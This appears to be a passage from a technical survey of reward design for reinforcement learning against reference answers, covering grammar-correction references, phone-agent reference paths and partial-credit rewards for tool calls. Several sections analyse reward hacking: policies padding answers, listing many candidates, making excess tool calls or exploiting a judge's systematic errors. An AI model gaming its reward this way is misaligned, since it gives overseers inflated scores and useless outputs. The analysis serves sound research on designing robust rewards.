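This long tail explains why extra references help less and less. If a share p of people would write a given correction, it appears on a list of M independent references with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. With 20 references, that probability is 88% for a correction that 10% of people would write, 18% for one that 1% would write, and 2% for one that 0.1% would write. The first few references include the popular corrections, and most references after that add a rare one.

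Choshen and Abend then scored an imaginary perfect system, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among valid corrections as people do. With 20 references, only about half of its outputs exactly matched a reference, and each further reference added 0.4 percentage points. With two references, the usual number at the time, its F0.5 was 0.42. Two real systems scored higher while making very few changes. Dividing all scores by the perfect system's score doesn't fix the problem, because some imperfect systems would then score above 100%.

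Adding references still weakens the incentive to leave text unchanged. In another experiment, Choshen and Abend took a system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. With more references, up to ten, the selected candidates changed more words. They found the same for text simplification, using the maximum score over the references. The selected candidates left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. These experiments selected among finished outputs without training a policy, so they show which outputs score highest but not how far training would shift a policy.

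Language models can now write the extra references. In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models propose corrections for 38,692 sentences that each had one human reference, then kept only the edits that a small classifier judged valid. In the training portion, this filtering cut the average number of candidates per sentence from 11.54 to 3.90. On a human-labelled test set, 85% of the edits the classifier accepted were valid, so the longer lists probably contain a fair number of wrong references, which cause false matches.

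Zhan and colleagues used supervised learning to retrain eight correction systems on the longer lists. The systems gained 0.15 to 0.47 points on a standard F0.5 score and 0.5 to 1.9 points on a new metric that uses the same classifier to accept edits missing from the references. The new metric can credit valid corrections that the standard score rejects, but because the classifier also chose the training data, its mistakes can affect both training and scoring.

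### Current models change too much

Choshen and Abend studied systems that corrected too little, but language models that are simply asked to correct a text now correct too much. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. When asked to fix all grammar and spelling errors, every model had high recall but low precision, because it also polished sentences that were already correct.

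Instructions can reverse this. Telling the models to make minimal edits lowered their recall by 6 to 22 points and raised F0.5 for all of them except Claude Opus 4.6, whose F0.5 barely changed. Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision on the main test set rose from 53% to 74% when it was given examples, a list of error types and 15 sentences per request.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reports the worst over-correction on website text, which contains few errors. Only 19.8% of the edits by Llama-3.1-8B matched a reference. Keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight sampled outputs raised precision to 37.9% but cut recall from 61.5% to 33.1%.

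Models trained on reference corrections can still be too cautious. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) combines a language model that changes too much with a smaller fine-tuned model that makes few wrong changes but misses errors. The old finding of excessive caution therefore still holds for systems trained or tuned on short reference lists, whereas a general-purpose model starts out changing too much.

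Some of what is measured as over-correction consists of valid corrections that the references lack. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two language models judged each correction, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The final judgments favored GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equally valid in 38.2%. Nearly three quarters of the mismatched corrections were therefore judged at least as good as the reference. The share may well be lower for a model without fine-tuning, which rewrites more freely.

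Reference-based scores do especially badly on fluent rewrites. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics' rankings of correction systems with human rankings. ERRANT, a standard metric that compares edits with reference edits, had a correlation of 0.39 with the human rankings, which fell to −0.58 when two sets of fluent corrections written by people were added to the comparison. Human judges rated these rewrites highly, but ERRANT penalised them for differing from the references.

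Reinforcement learning against a short reference list should remove many needless edits from an over-correcting model's output, a goal of recent designs. *CSRP* (2026), for example, trains a Chinese correction model with GRPO and a reward that favours a large improvement from few edits. But the same training also discourages valid corrections that the list lacks, and the trainer can't tell from a reference-based score which kind of edit has disappeared.

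Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, used a reward that shows how much depends on the details. It gives full credit for matching any one listed correction:

| Sentence | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | keeps it | 4 or 6 |
| Correct | changes it | −0.1 |
| Wrong | matches a listed correction | 2.1 |
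| Wrong | changes it without a match | 0.1 |
| Wrong | leaves it unchanged | −0.05 |

They tried rewards of 4 and 6 for keeping a correct sentence and chose 6, which gave the better F0.5. If we apply the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to whole sentences, leaving a sentence alone has an expected reward of 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 1.16. Correcting it has a higher expected reward only if coverage is above 92%, or above 58% with the smaller bonus of 4. From these numbers, we would expect the model to make very few corrections.

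However, the trained model's recall rose on both test sets, slightly on the main one, from 46.2% to 47.0%, and from 41.7% to 47.9% on the second. Precision on the main test set also rose, from 58.0% to 60.7%.

The likely reason is that GRPO normalises rewards within each group. For a correct sentence, every output earns either the bonus or −0.1 (ignoring a small formatting reward), so a bonus of 4 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 6. For an incorrect sentence where no output matches a reference, edits earn 0.1 and unchanged copies earn −0.05. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this small gap into full-sized advantages for editing. This counteracts the tendency to leave text unchanged, but it reinforces bad edits as much as good ones.

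### Rewarding only one path through an app

The grammar studies mostly measure how references affect scores, but a recent experiment with phone agents measured how they affect training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, used MobileGym, a simulator of phone apps, to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads screenshots and responds by tapping or typing.

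The researchers trained two versions of the agent on 192 kinds of task. The first earned a reward whenever it passed the task's goal check, whatever route it took. The second earned a reward only if it also followed a reference path, a fixed sequence of operations, with one path for each kind of task. The apps, tasks and available routes were the same for both, and only the rewarded routes differed. Both versions then attempted 465 test tasks, where any route counted.

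| Training | Successes out of 465 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 38.71% |
| Any path rewarded | 240 | 51.61% |
| One path rewarded | 191 | 41.08% |

Training produced 60 extra successes when it rewarded any path, but only 11 when it rewarded a single path. If the test attempts were independent, the standard error of this 10.5-point gap would be about 3.3 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

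In one group of eight attempts to delete an alarm, six deleted it through the alarm's edit screen, one deleted it by long-pressing it in the list, and one failed. Only the long press was on the reference path, so it received a reward of 1 and the other seven attempts received 0. The mean reward was 0.125 and the standard deviation was 0.354 (using n − 1). The long press therefore received an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = +2.475, and each of the other seven, including the six that had deleted the alarm, received (0 − 0.125) / 0.354 = −0.354.

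Training thus gave the six valid deletions the same negative advantage as the failure, making them less likely. If the reward had accepted any successful path, all seven successes would have received +0.354 and the failure −2.475. The six deletions took three actions each, as did the long press, so only the reference explains why they were treated differently.

If the reward rejects every success in a group of eight attempts, all eight rewards are 0 and the group produces no update. In a task about the cost of a drive, six of eight attempts succeeded, but the reward rejected them because they tapped the text field before typing, a step missing from the reference. A reward that accepted any successful path would have given the six successes advantages of +0.54 and the two failures −1.62. In a weather task, all eight attempts succeeded and the reward rejected them all. This did no harm, because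 accepting all eight would also have produced no update.

Such rejections were common. Over the training run with one rewarded path, the agent reached the goal in 600 of 1,536 attempts, but only 333 of these (56%) followed the reference path and earned the reward, even though training was pushing the agent towards such paths. In two of the 16 training steps, no group produced any signal.

The experiment compares one path with all paths, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a second or third reference would recover. The driving task shows that part of the loss comes from a strict matcher. A more lenient matcher could have ignored an extra tap on a text field, since the tap hardly makes the solution different. Wang and colleagues tested only one base model and one simulator.

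### The case for a narrow reference, and two alternatives

Builders have good reasons to use a single reference path anyway. A recorded demonstration is easy to collect, and a trainer can compare proposed actions with it without running the app. It can also provide a reward at every step, whereas a goal check usually gives one reward at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of 20 actions caused a failure. Matching a single path is also hard to game, because the policy has to produce a specific action chosen in advance.

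The MobileGym experiment suggests that following the reference path is a fairly reliable sign that an attempt reached the goal. Of the 348 attempts that followed it, only 15 missed the goal. The experiment doesn't test the benefit of step-by-step rewards, because both versions got a single reward at the end of each attempt.

Checking the final state, as the any-path version did, solves the problem of valid routes missing from the reference list, and the results clearly favour it for phone tasks in a simulator. But it rarely works on live websites, because a trainer usually can't inspect or reset them, and a corrected sentence has no final state to check beyond the text itself.

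The other alternative keeps a reward at every step but replaces the reference with a judge model. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents this way. The current policy first browses live websites, and the trainer saves each situation the policy encounters. The policy then proposes several actions for each saved situation. These actions are never carried out, so the judge has to predict whether each one would help, based on the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed click marked. The trainer computes group-relative advantages from these verdicts.

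He and colleagues compared this with a reward for matching the action the policy had taken in an earlier successful attempt. They first trained both versions on the same situations, all from successful attempts, and tested them on the WebVoyager web benchmark. The untrained four-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 27.5% of tasks, the version with references on 34.7%, and versions with two different judges on 36.6% and 36.8%. The gap of about two points between the references and the judges could easily be chance, since the test had only a few hundred tasks.

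The full method scored 42.4% on WebVoyager, against 34.7% for the version with references. It had more situations to learn from, because a judge can also score actions in failed attempts, which have no reference action to match. This probably accounts for most of the gain. The full method also led 34.7% to 27.8% on a second benchmark, but on a third the version with references was slightly ahead, at 29.9% against 28.8%.

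One of the two judges accepted about half of the proposed actions and the other more than 70%, yet the trained agents performed almost equally well. He and colleagues explain that GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the judge only has to separate better actions from worse ones in the same situation. They also expect random errors to average out over many updates.

That reasoning doesn't cover systematic errors. If a judge reliably accepts a certain kind of useless click, the policy can learn to make that click, much as the policies in Gupta and Joshi's survey learned to trigger their checkers' mistakes. The policy can't do this with a reference path, because a useless click earns nothing unless it is on the path. The test results can't rule the problem out, because another language model, GPT-5, decided which attempts had succeeded.

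## Partial credit for answers close to a reference

When every output in a group fails, a binary reward produces no update. A graded matcher gives partial credit for closeness to a reference, so training can still favour the failed outputs that came closer. But this also rewards wrong outputs, and experiments have given mixed results on whether the benefit outweighs that drawback.

### How often all-or-nothing scoring gives no signal

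Outputs with several parts are especially likely to fail exact match. Suppose a tool call has five fields, and the policy gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It gets the whole call right only 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time, so in a group of four, all four calls fail with probability 0.92⁴ = 72%, and the group produces no update. If the matcher instead counted correct fields, all four calls would get the same score in only about 2% of groups.

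GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of these score differences has little effect. The best output gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 or 0, 0, 0 and 1. A trainer who sets partial credit at 0.1 to keep its influence small therefore still gets a full-sized update towards a wrong answer whenever that answer is the best in its group.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss of information for rewards that add up several components, such as correct formatting and a correct tool call. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem. In five training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy improved its tool calls but never learned the required output format. Normalising each component separately before adding them raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

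### Four ways to measure closeness

The simplest graded matchers, such as token F1, measure word overlap. They ignore word order, so "man bites dog" scores 1 against "dog bites man".

Sequence similarity takes order into account. A common version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Counting in words, "man bites dog" needs two substitutions to match "dog bites man" and scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Counting in characters, the misspelling "Plascentia" scores 0.9 against "Placentia", though its token F1 is 0. But the wrong date "June 3 1943" scores 0.91 against "June 2 1943", higher than its token F1 of 0.67.

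For tool calls, a matcher can compare the tool name, parameter names and parameter values separately. This ignores harmless differences, such as parameter order, and gives credit for the parts that are right.

A judge model can also grade an answer, say from 0 to 10, instead of just marking it right or wrong. It can recognise a good paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. However, small differences between grades may be noise, and GRPO magnifies them.

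### ToolRL's formula

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a field-by-field reward and used it to train models on 4,000 examples of tool use. It adds three scores:

- **Tool names:** the number of tool names that the output and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same fraction for the parameter names of each reference call, added up over the calls.
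- **Parameter values:** the number of reference parameters for which the output gives the right value.

The highest possible total is S = 1 + (number of reference calls) + (number of reference parameters). The reward rescales the total to run from −3 to 3:

R = 6 × (total / S) − 3

The policy also gets 1 point for following the output format, whether or not its calls are right.

Suppose a user says "Wake me at 7 on Monday", and the reference is `create_alarm(time="07:00", day="Monday")`. With one call and two parameters, S = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A perfect call scores 4 out of 4, so R = 3. If the day is wrong, the total is 3 and R = 1.5. If the time is also wrong, the total is 2 and R = 0. A call that matches nothing in the reference gets R = −3.

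A reference can also contain several calls that the policy must all make. If the user asks for the weather in Paris and Rome, the reference has two calls to the same tool, and the policy may make them in either order. The trainer therefore tries the possible pairings between output calls and reference calls and keeps the one with the highest total. If the policy calls the tool for Rome and then Oslo, the trainer pairs its Rome call with the reference's Rome call, for a total of 4 out of 5 and a reward of 1.8. This maximum is over pairings within one reference. If there were several acceptable sets of calls, the trainer would take a second maximum over those sets.

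### Credit for the wrong tool

The three scores are separate, so arguments can earn credit even when they go to the wrong tool. If the policy calls `delete_alarm(time="07:00", day="Monday")`, it gets 0 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values, so R = 1.5 under the formula as written. Deleting the alarm earns as much as setting it for the wrong day, and more than setting it for the wrong day and time. The tool's name counts for less as the number of parameters grows. With five parameters, the wrong tool with the right arguments would earn 2.14 out of 3.

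The formula gives this credit, but the training runs may not have, depending on how the code pairs calls. If it pairs only calls to the same tool, the `delete_alarm` call gets −3. Project Lifelong Agents, in its summary of ToolRL, describes the values as compared "in matched tool calls", which fits code with or without that restriction.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that rules this out by making each level of credit depend on the one before. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if its parameter names are exactly right, and another 0.3 if all the values are right as well. A call to the wrong tool earns nothing, whatever its arguments. The table compares the rewards for the alarm request, leaving out the points for format.

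| Output | Binary | ToolRL, as written | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_alarm`, 07:00, Monday | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| `create_alarm`, 07:00, Tuesday | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| `create_alarm`, 08:00, Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| `create_alarm`, 07:00, no day | 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| `delete_alarm`, 07:00, Monday | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

If a group consists of the four wrong calls, the binary reward produces no update. ToolRL's formula gives `delete_alarm` an advantage of +0.90, so training makes it more likely, while MATCH gives it −1.57.

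MATCH is also coarser than ToolRL because it gives 0.7 whether one value is wrong or both are, so the policy gets no credit for fixing one of two mistakes. It pairs calls one reference at a time, which can miss the best overall pairing. In the weather example, the Paris reference could be paired with the Rome call, since both available calls score 0.7 against it, leaving only the Oslo call for the Rome reference. MATCH also does not penalise extra calls, so the policy can raise its score by trying several candidates.

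The same kind of gate helps with other rewards that are easy to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. The policy maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. Halving the weight of the length reward changed little. With their method, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more of its answers exceeded the limit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, similarly recommends that people with only a few GPUs add partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, then make that credit depend on correctness once the policy starts gaming it.

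### Conflicting results

Qian and colleagues compared their partial-credit reward with a version that gave credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matched the reference. All three models they trained scored higher with partial credit on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. Two rewards of intermediate strictness mostly led to scores in between.

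Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. Their binary reward is 1 if the output format, the tool and all the arguments are right, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with rewards that gave 0.2 for the format, or 0.2 each for the format and the tool name, even if the call was wrong. On BFCL's "live" calls, which come from real users, accuracy was 80.4% with the binary reward, 79.6% with credit for format and 76.6% with credit for both. They attribute the lower accuracy to reward hacking, and suggest that the policy learned superficial features such as formatting without learning to make correct calls.

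Song and colleagues trained a question-answering search agent with token F1 as the reward and with exact match as the reward, and token F1 worked far better. The table shows the main comparisons. The tests differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Test | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | BFCL, overall | 36.7% | 46.2% |
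| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | BFCL, overall | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | BFCL, overall | 36.0% | 44.1% |
| Zhang, Dong and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | BFCL, live calls | 80.4% | 76.6% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Three question sets | 39.7% | 60.6% |

The search result is weaker evidence for partial credit than it looks. Song and colleagues also trained a version with containment match, which is as binary as exact match and gave the same rewards of 1 and −1. It scored 59.5%, about a point below token F1. So the exact-match version probably did worse because it was strict about extra words, not because it lacked partial credit. Most of its deficit also came from two of the three question sets. It scored 62.0% on the third, HotpotQA, against 65.4% for token F1, but 29.0% against 63.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though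 it had trained on questions from both sets. Such an uneven gap suggests that something specific went wrong in that run.

The two tool-calling studies rewarded different things. ToolRL gave credit for individual arguments, which Tool-N1 never tried. Even ToolRL's strictest reward gave a separate point for format, so it is closer to Tool-N1's format-credit reward than to its fully binary one. It's quite possible that credit for arguments helps and credit for merely naming the right tool hurts.

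The models also started from different levels. Before training, Qian and colleagues' smallest Qwen model got 16% of BFCL's synthetic calls right and the Llama model 17%, and partial credit improved their overall scores by 9.5 and 8.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 43% and gained only 1.6 points. The Tool-N1 model already got over 60% of live calls right before training, so it would seldom have had a group in which every answer failed. This fits the argument that partial credit matters most when a policy rarely succeeds. Tool-N1 also trained on roughly 70,000 examples, compared with 4,000 for ToolRL, so getting nothing from some of them would have mattered less.

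Some of these results are sensitive to other details of the reward, though. The smallest Qwen model's gain came largely from cases where no tool was suitable. It correctly declined to call one in 56% of those cases with partial credit, but in only 12% with the strict reward. Its accuracy on synthetic calls hardly differed (78.0% against 76.4%). Other changes to the reward lowered the 56% about as much. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning reduced it to 5%, and giving correctness less weight reduced it to 16%. For the Llama model, partial credit did improve the calls themselves, raising accuracy on one set of synthetic calls from 52.0% to 74.4%.

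Results also vary between laboratories. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with ToolRL's method and got an average of 50.6% on live calls. Qian and colleagues reported 60.7%, although the two groups measured similar scores for the untrained model. Details of the training or testing may account for this ten-point difference. It is about half as large as the effect that Qian and colleagues found for partial credit on the same model's live calls (60.7% against 41.3%).

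*MATCH* makes the most direct comparison. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same 4,000 examples with each of three rewards, once using all the examples in every pass and once using a curriculum that picked examples of suitable difficulty for the current policy. They tested the models on BFCL and on API-Bank, another benchmark of tool calls.

| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, curriculum |
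|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| ToolRL | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MATCH (gated) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

Partial credit outperformed the binary reward in every column, and the gated reward outperformed ToolRL's. On API-Bank, ToolRL's reward led the binary one by 3.9 points without the curriculum and by 0.5 with it. This makes sense if choosing examples at the right difficulty also reduces the number of groups in which every attempt fails.

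The evidence for the gate is more mixed. The API-Bank percentages correspond to 597 tasks, so the standard error of a difference is about 2.7 points. The gate's 2.3-point lead without the curriculum could easily be chance. Its 6.9-point lead with the curriculum is probably too large to come from the choice of test tasks, but Liu, Yin and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these comparisons, so variation between runs could still explain it. If ToolRL's code already gives no credit for calling the wrong tool, the improvement must come from some other difference, such as MATCH's coarser steps.

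A further test supports giving credit for arguments. With the curriculum, a model trained with a reward that checked only the tool's name scored 64.2% on API-Bank, little better than the untrained model's 62.5%. Checking the parameter names as well raised the score to 69.5%, and adding a check of the values raised it to 72.2%. The exact weights mattered less, with scores between 69.3% and 72.5% for seven ways of dividing the credit between the three levels.

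In a larger study, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets and a mixture of them, but they reported no results for a binary reward. Their graded reward gives 0.2 for a readable call, 0.3 for the right tool and, if the tool is right, up to 0.5 for the arguments. It therefore combines a gate with credit for each value. On the alarm request, it would give 0.75 with one wrong value, 0.5 with two and 0.2 for calling `delete_alarm`. Their code includes a binary option modelled on Tool-N1, and running it on the same models would help to show whether the benefit of partial credit shrinks as models get stronger.

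On current evidence, partial credit for arguments when the tool is correct probably helps a policy that rarely gets a whole call right. Once a policy usually chooses the right tool, there is much less reason to reward that choice alone.

### The pull of the nearest reference

These tool-calling experiments used one reference per example. With several references, only the best match counts, so a small change to an output raises its reward only if it brings the output closer to the nearest reference, or closer to another reference than it was to the nearest one. Which changes improve a wrong output therefore depends on the reference it already resembles.

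In the Henry VIII question, the wording of a wrong answer can decide which correct answer the policy moves towards, even when the meaning is the same. Suppose the policy wrongly places his birth at Westminster. "Westminster Palace" has a token F1 of 0.50 against "Greenwich Palace" and 0.40 against "Palace of Placentia", so its nearest reference is "Greenwich Palace". "Palace of Westminster" scores 0.40 against "Greenwich Palace" and 0.67 against "Palace of Placentia", so its nearest reference is "Palace of Placentia".

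It can also move towards the answer it is less likely to get right. Language models write from left to right, so rewarding "Palace of Westminster" makes the opening "Palace of" more likely in general. Suppose that when the policy uses this opening, it continues with "Placentia" 1% of the time and otherwise with "Westminster". When it puts the name first, it writes "Greenwich" 10% of the time and otherwise "Westminster". The expected rewards are:

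| Form of the answer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Palace of …" | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.67 = 0.67 |
| "… Palace" | 0.10 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55 |

Exact match favours "… Palace", the form in which the policy is right ten times as often. Token F1 favours "Palace of …", because wrong answers in that form share an extra word, "of", with a reference. Token F1 would favour "… Palace" only if the policy wrote "Greenwich" more than about 34% of the time in that form. Adding a second correct answer to the list created this problem, since "Palace of Westminster" would score only 0.40 if "Greenwich Palace" were the sole reference.

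Rewarding similarity to the nearest reference is often useful. If a policy has nearly learned one valid way of calling a tool, it makes sense to finish learning that one, whereas averaging over references would move it towards a mixture that might not work. However, the reference that looks most like the policy's current answer may not be the easiest one for it to learn.

### When a near miss becomes a stopping point

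Partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged if only valid outputs can get the top score and the policy can work out which output gets it for each input. The best policy then always gives a top-scoring output, since moving any probability to a lower-scoring one reduces the expected reward. ToolRL's formula reserves the top score for valid outputs when there is a single, correct reference call. Token F1 nearly does the same, but it also gives the top score to a reference with its words reordered, such as "Palace Greenwich".

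The second condition often fails, because a policy may have to guess. Suppose it gives June 2, 1943 a 40% chance of being right, and three different days in May 1944 a 20% chance each. Under exact match, its best answer is "June 2, 1943", which has an expected reward of 0.40. Under token F1, any one of the full May dates has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.47. But "May 1944" scores 0.8 against each of the three, so its expected reward is higher, at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The best policy therefore gives an answer that never fully matches the reference, and more training won't change that unless the policy learns more about the date.

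A policy can also get stuck on a near miss even though it sometimes produces a better answer. If it answers "Palace of Westminster" 99.9% of the time and "Palace of Placentia" otherwise, a group of eight contains the correct answer less than 1% of the time. In the other groups, all eight outputs score 0.67, so the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. A binary reward would be no better at this point. Partial credit does its harm earlier, when it moves the policy away from "… Palace", where it would have found a correct answer more often.

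Gating prevents some of these traps in tool calls, which have an obvious field to check first, but short answers have no such field. Ignoring scores below a threshold would not separate the correct answer "Greenwich Palace in London" from the wrong answer "Palace of Westminster", because both have a token F1 of 0.67.

Another option is to give easy credit early in training and then phase it out. Qian and colleagues tried something similar by gradually shifting weight from the format reward to correctness. This raised the overall BFCL score from 44.1% to 46.9% for the Llama model and from 53.0% to 53.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it slightly for the smallest model. An abrupt switch after 30 steps lowered the scores of all three. They did not try phasing out the credit for partly correct calls, which would be the credit most likely to keep a policy producing nearly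 correct answers.

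## Answers that gain reward by naming many candidates

A policy that is uncertain between several answers can name them all and earn the reward if one matches the reference. Suppose the question is where Beethoven was born, the only reference is "Bonn", and the policy gives Bonn and Vienna similar probabilities. Under containment match, "Bonn, Vienna" earns the full reward without answering the question. This is the most common way to game a reference matcher, and a policy can discover it just by writing longer answers.

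### When listing pays

Suppose the reference is equally likely to be any of n one-word answers. Naming one answer earns 1/n on average under exact match, containment match and token F1, because the right word scores 1 and a wrong word scores 0. Listing all n answers earns 1 under containment match, because the list includes the reference, but 0 under exact match, because the list is not identical to the reference. Under token F1, the list earns 2/(n + 1), because it shares one word with the reference.

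| Candidates | Name one, any matcher | List all, containment match | List all, token F1 | List all, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

Token F1 reduces the reward for listing both cities, but listing still earns more on average than a blind guess. If the policy assigns probability p to Bonn and 1 − p to Vienna, naming only Bonn earns p on average, while listing both earns 2/3. Listing both is better unless the policy is more than two thirds sure of one city. Under containment match, an extra name doesn't reduce the reward, so listing both is better at any confidence below 100%.

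The same reasoning gives a general rule for F1. Let N be the number of words in the output, R the number in the reference, and m the expected number of shared words, so that the expected F1 is 2m / (N + R). Adding a word that has probability q of being another match changes the expected F1 to 2(m + q) / (N + R + 1). This is an increase whenever q is more than m / (N + R), which is half the current expected F1. A policy with an expected F1 of 0.9 therefore gains from adding another candidate only if that candidate has more than a 45% chance of being right, while at an expected F1 of 0.2 the chance only has to be more than 10%. F1 therefore discourages lists least when the policy's expected score is low, which is often the case early in training.

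Small details of the matcher can change the result. "Bonn or Vienna" scores only 0.50 because "or" counts as a third word, so it is never better than naming only the more likely city. Separating the cities with a comma doesn't add a word, because normalisation strips punctuation.

A longer reference list changes how many names are worth listing. If two of ten equally likely names are references, a single guess earns 0.20 on average under token F1. Listing all ten earns 0.18, because the maximum gives no extra credit for the second match. The policy still does best by hedging, since a list of three or four names earns 0.27 on average.

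GRPO favors lists more than these averages suggest. Suppose a single guess is right 20% of the time, while a list of ten names always includes the answer and earns 0.18. The guess has the higher expected reward. But in a group of three independent guesses and one list, all three guesses are wrong 51% of the time, which gives the list an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over all outcomes, the list's advantage is +0.69, so training makes lists more likely. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the list an average advantage of about −0.01.

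### Padded answers in question answering

In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained search agents to fill in words removed from Wikipedia passages. Their first reward was token recall, with no term for precision. For a one-word reference, this is the same as containment match. The policy made its answers much longer by adding a lot of irrelevant information, and a judge model rated it well below policies trained with other rewards.

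They then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), 0), 4)

An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty. Beyond that, each doubling of its length adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. The penalty made answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the policy still gamed the reward by listing candidates within the limit, which allows eight names when the reference is one word.

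The cap on the penalty leaves another loophole. An answer of any length that contains the reference earns at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while a short wrong answer earns 0. If the policy has only a 10% chance of being right with a short answer, it does better by writing a very long text that is sure to include the reference.

Using a judge model as the reward worked best. It scored 34.71 points higher than the recall reward and 19.48 points higher than the recall reward with a length penalty, so the penalty closed less than half of the gap. The same 72-billion-parameter model served as both the training judge and the evaluator, so part of the lead could come from answers that suit this particular judge. However, the longer answers under the recall reward are evidence of padding that doesn't depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues still report their main benchmark results as token recall, which a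 padded answer can inflate.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar problem in *ZEROSEARCH*, where they trained search agents with a language model standing in for the search engine. In early experiments with "exact match" as the reward, the policy wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, so the researchers switched to token F1.

Strict exact match can't explain this behaviour, because any extra word that survives normalisation reduces the reward from 1 to 0. Sun and colleagues define exact match this way for their evaluation but give no formula for the reward they abandoned. That reward was probably a containment match that they also called exact match, much as R1-Searcher calls its containment test "cover exact match". The case is therefore good evidence against using containment match as a reward, but not against using strict exact match.

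### Extra tool calls

An agent can hedge with actions as well as words. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with software tools. A typical question requires the agent to look up a compound's database number and then use it to get the molecular weight. Each question has one reference chain of two to six tool calls.

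One version of the reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. After 100 training steps, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference chains. It called 98% of the reference tools, but only 20% of its calls were to the right tool, down from 85% before training. In 97% of attempts, it ran out of turns without giving an answer, which did not lower its reward because the reward depended only on the calls.

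About half of the calls were to a tool that the agent had already used. Calling a tool again can raise recall only if the arguments are different, so the agent may have been guessing at the arguments in some of these calls.

Dariani and colleagues also tried three rewards that replaced recall with F1. With each, the agent made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, seldom repeated a tool, and always finished with an answer. The difference is far too large to be noise, and it fits the rule that an extra candidate is worth adding only if its chance of being correct is at least half the current F1. The untrained model already had an F1 of 86% on tool names, so an extra tool was worth calling only if it had roughly a 43% chance of being in the reference, whereas under recall any chance above zero was enough.

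Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, make the same argument about their coverage reward, which measures the share of required steps that an agent completes in a valid order. They add a penalty for extra calls, but allow some slack because an agent may need to look something up first. A task with n reference calls has a budget B of n plus half of n, rounded up, and the penalty is

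0.5 × (calls beyond the budget) / B

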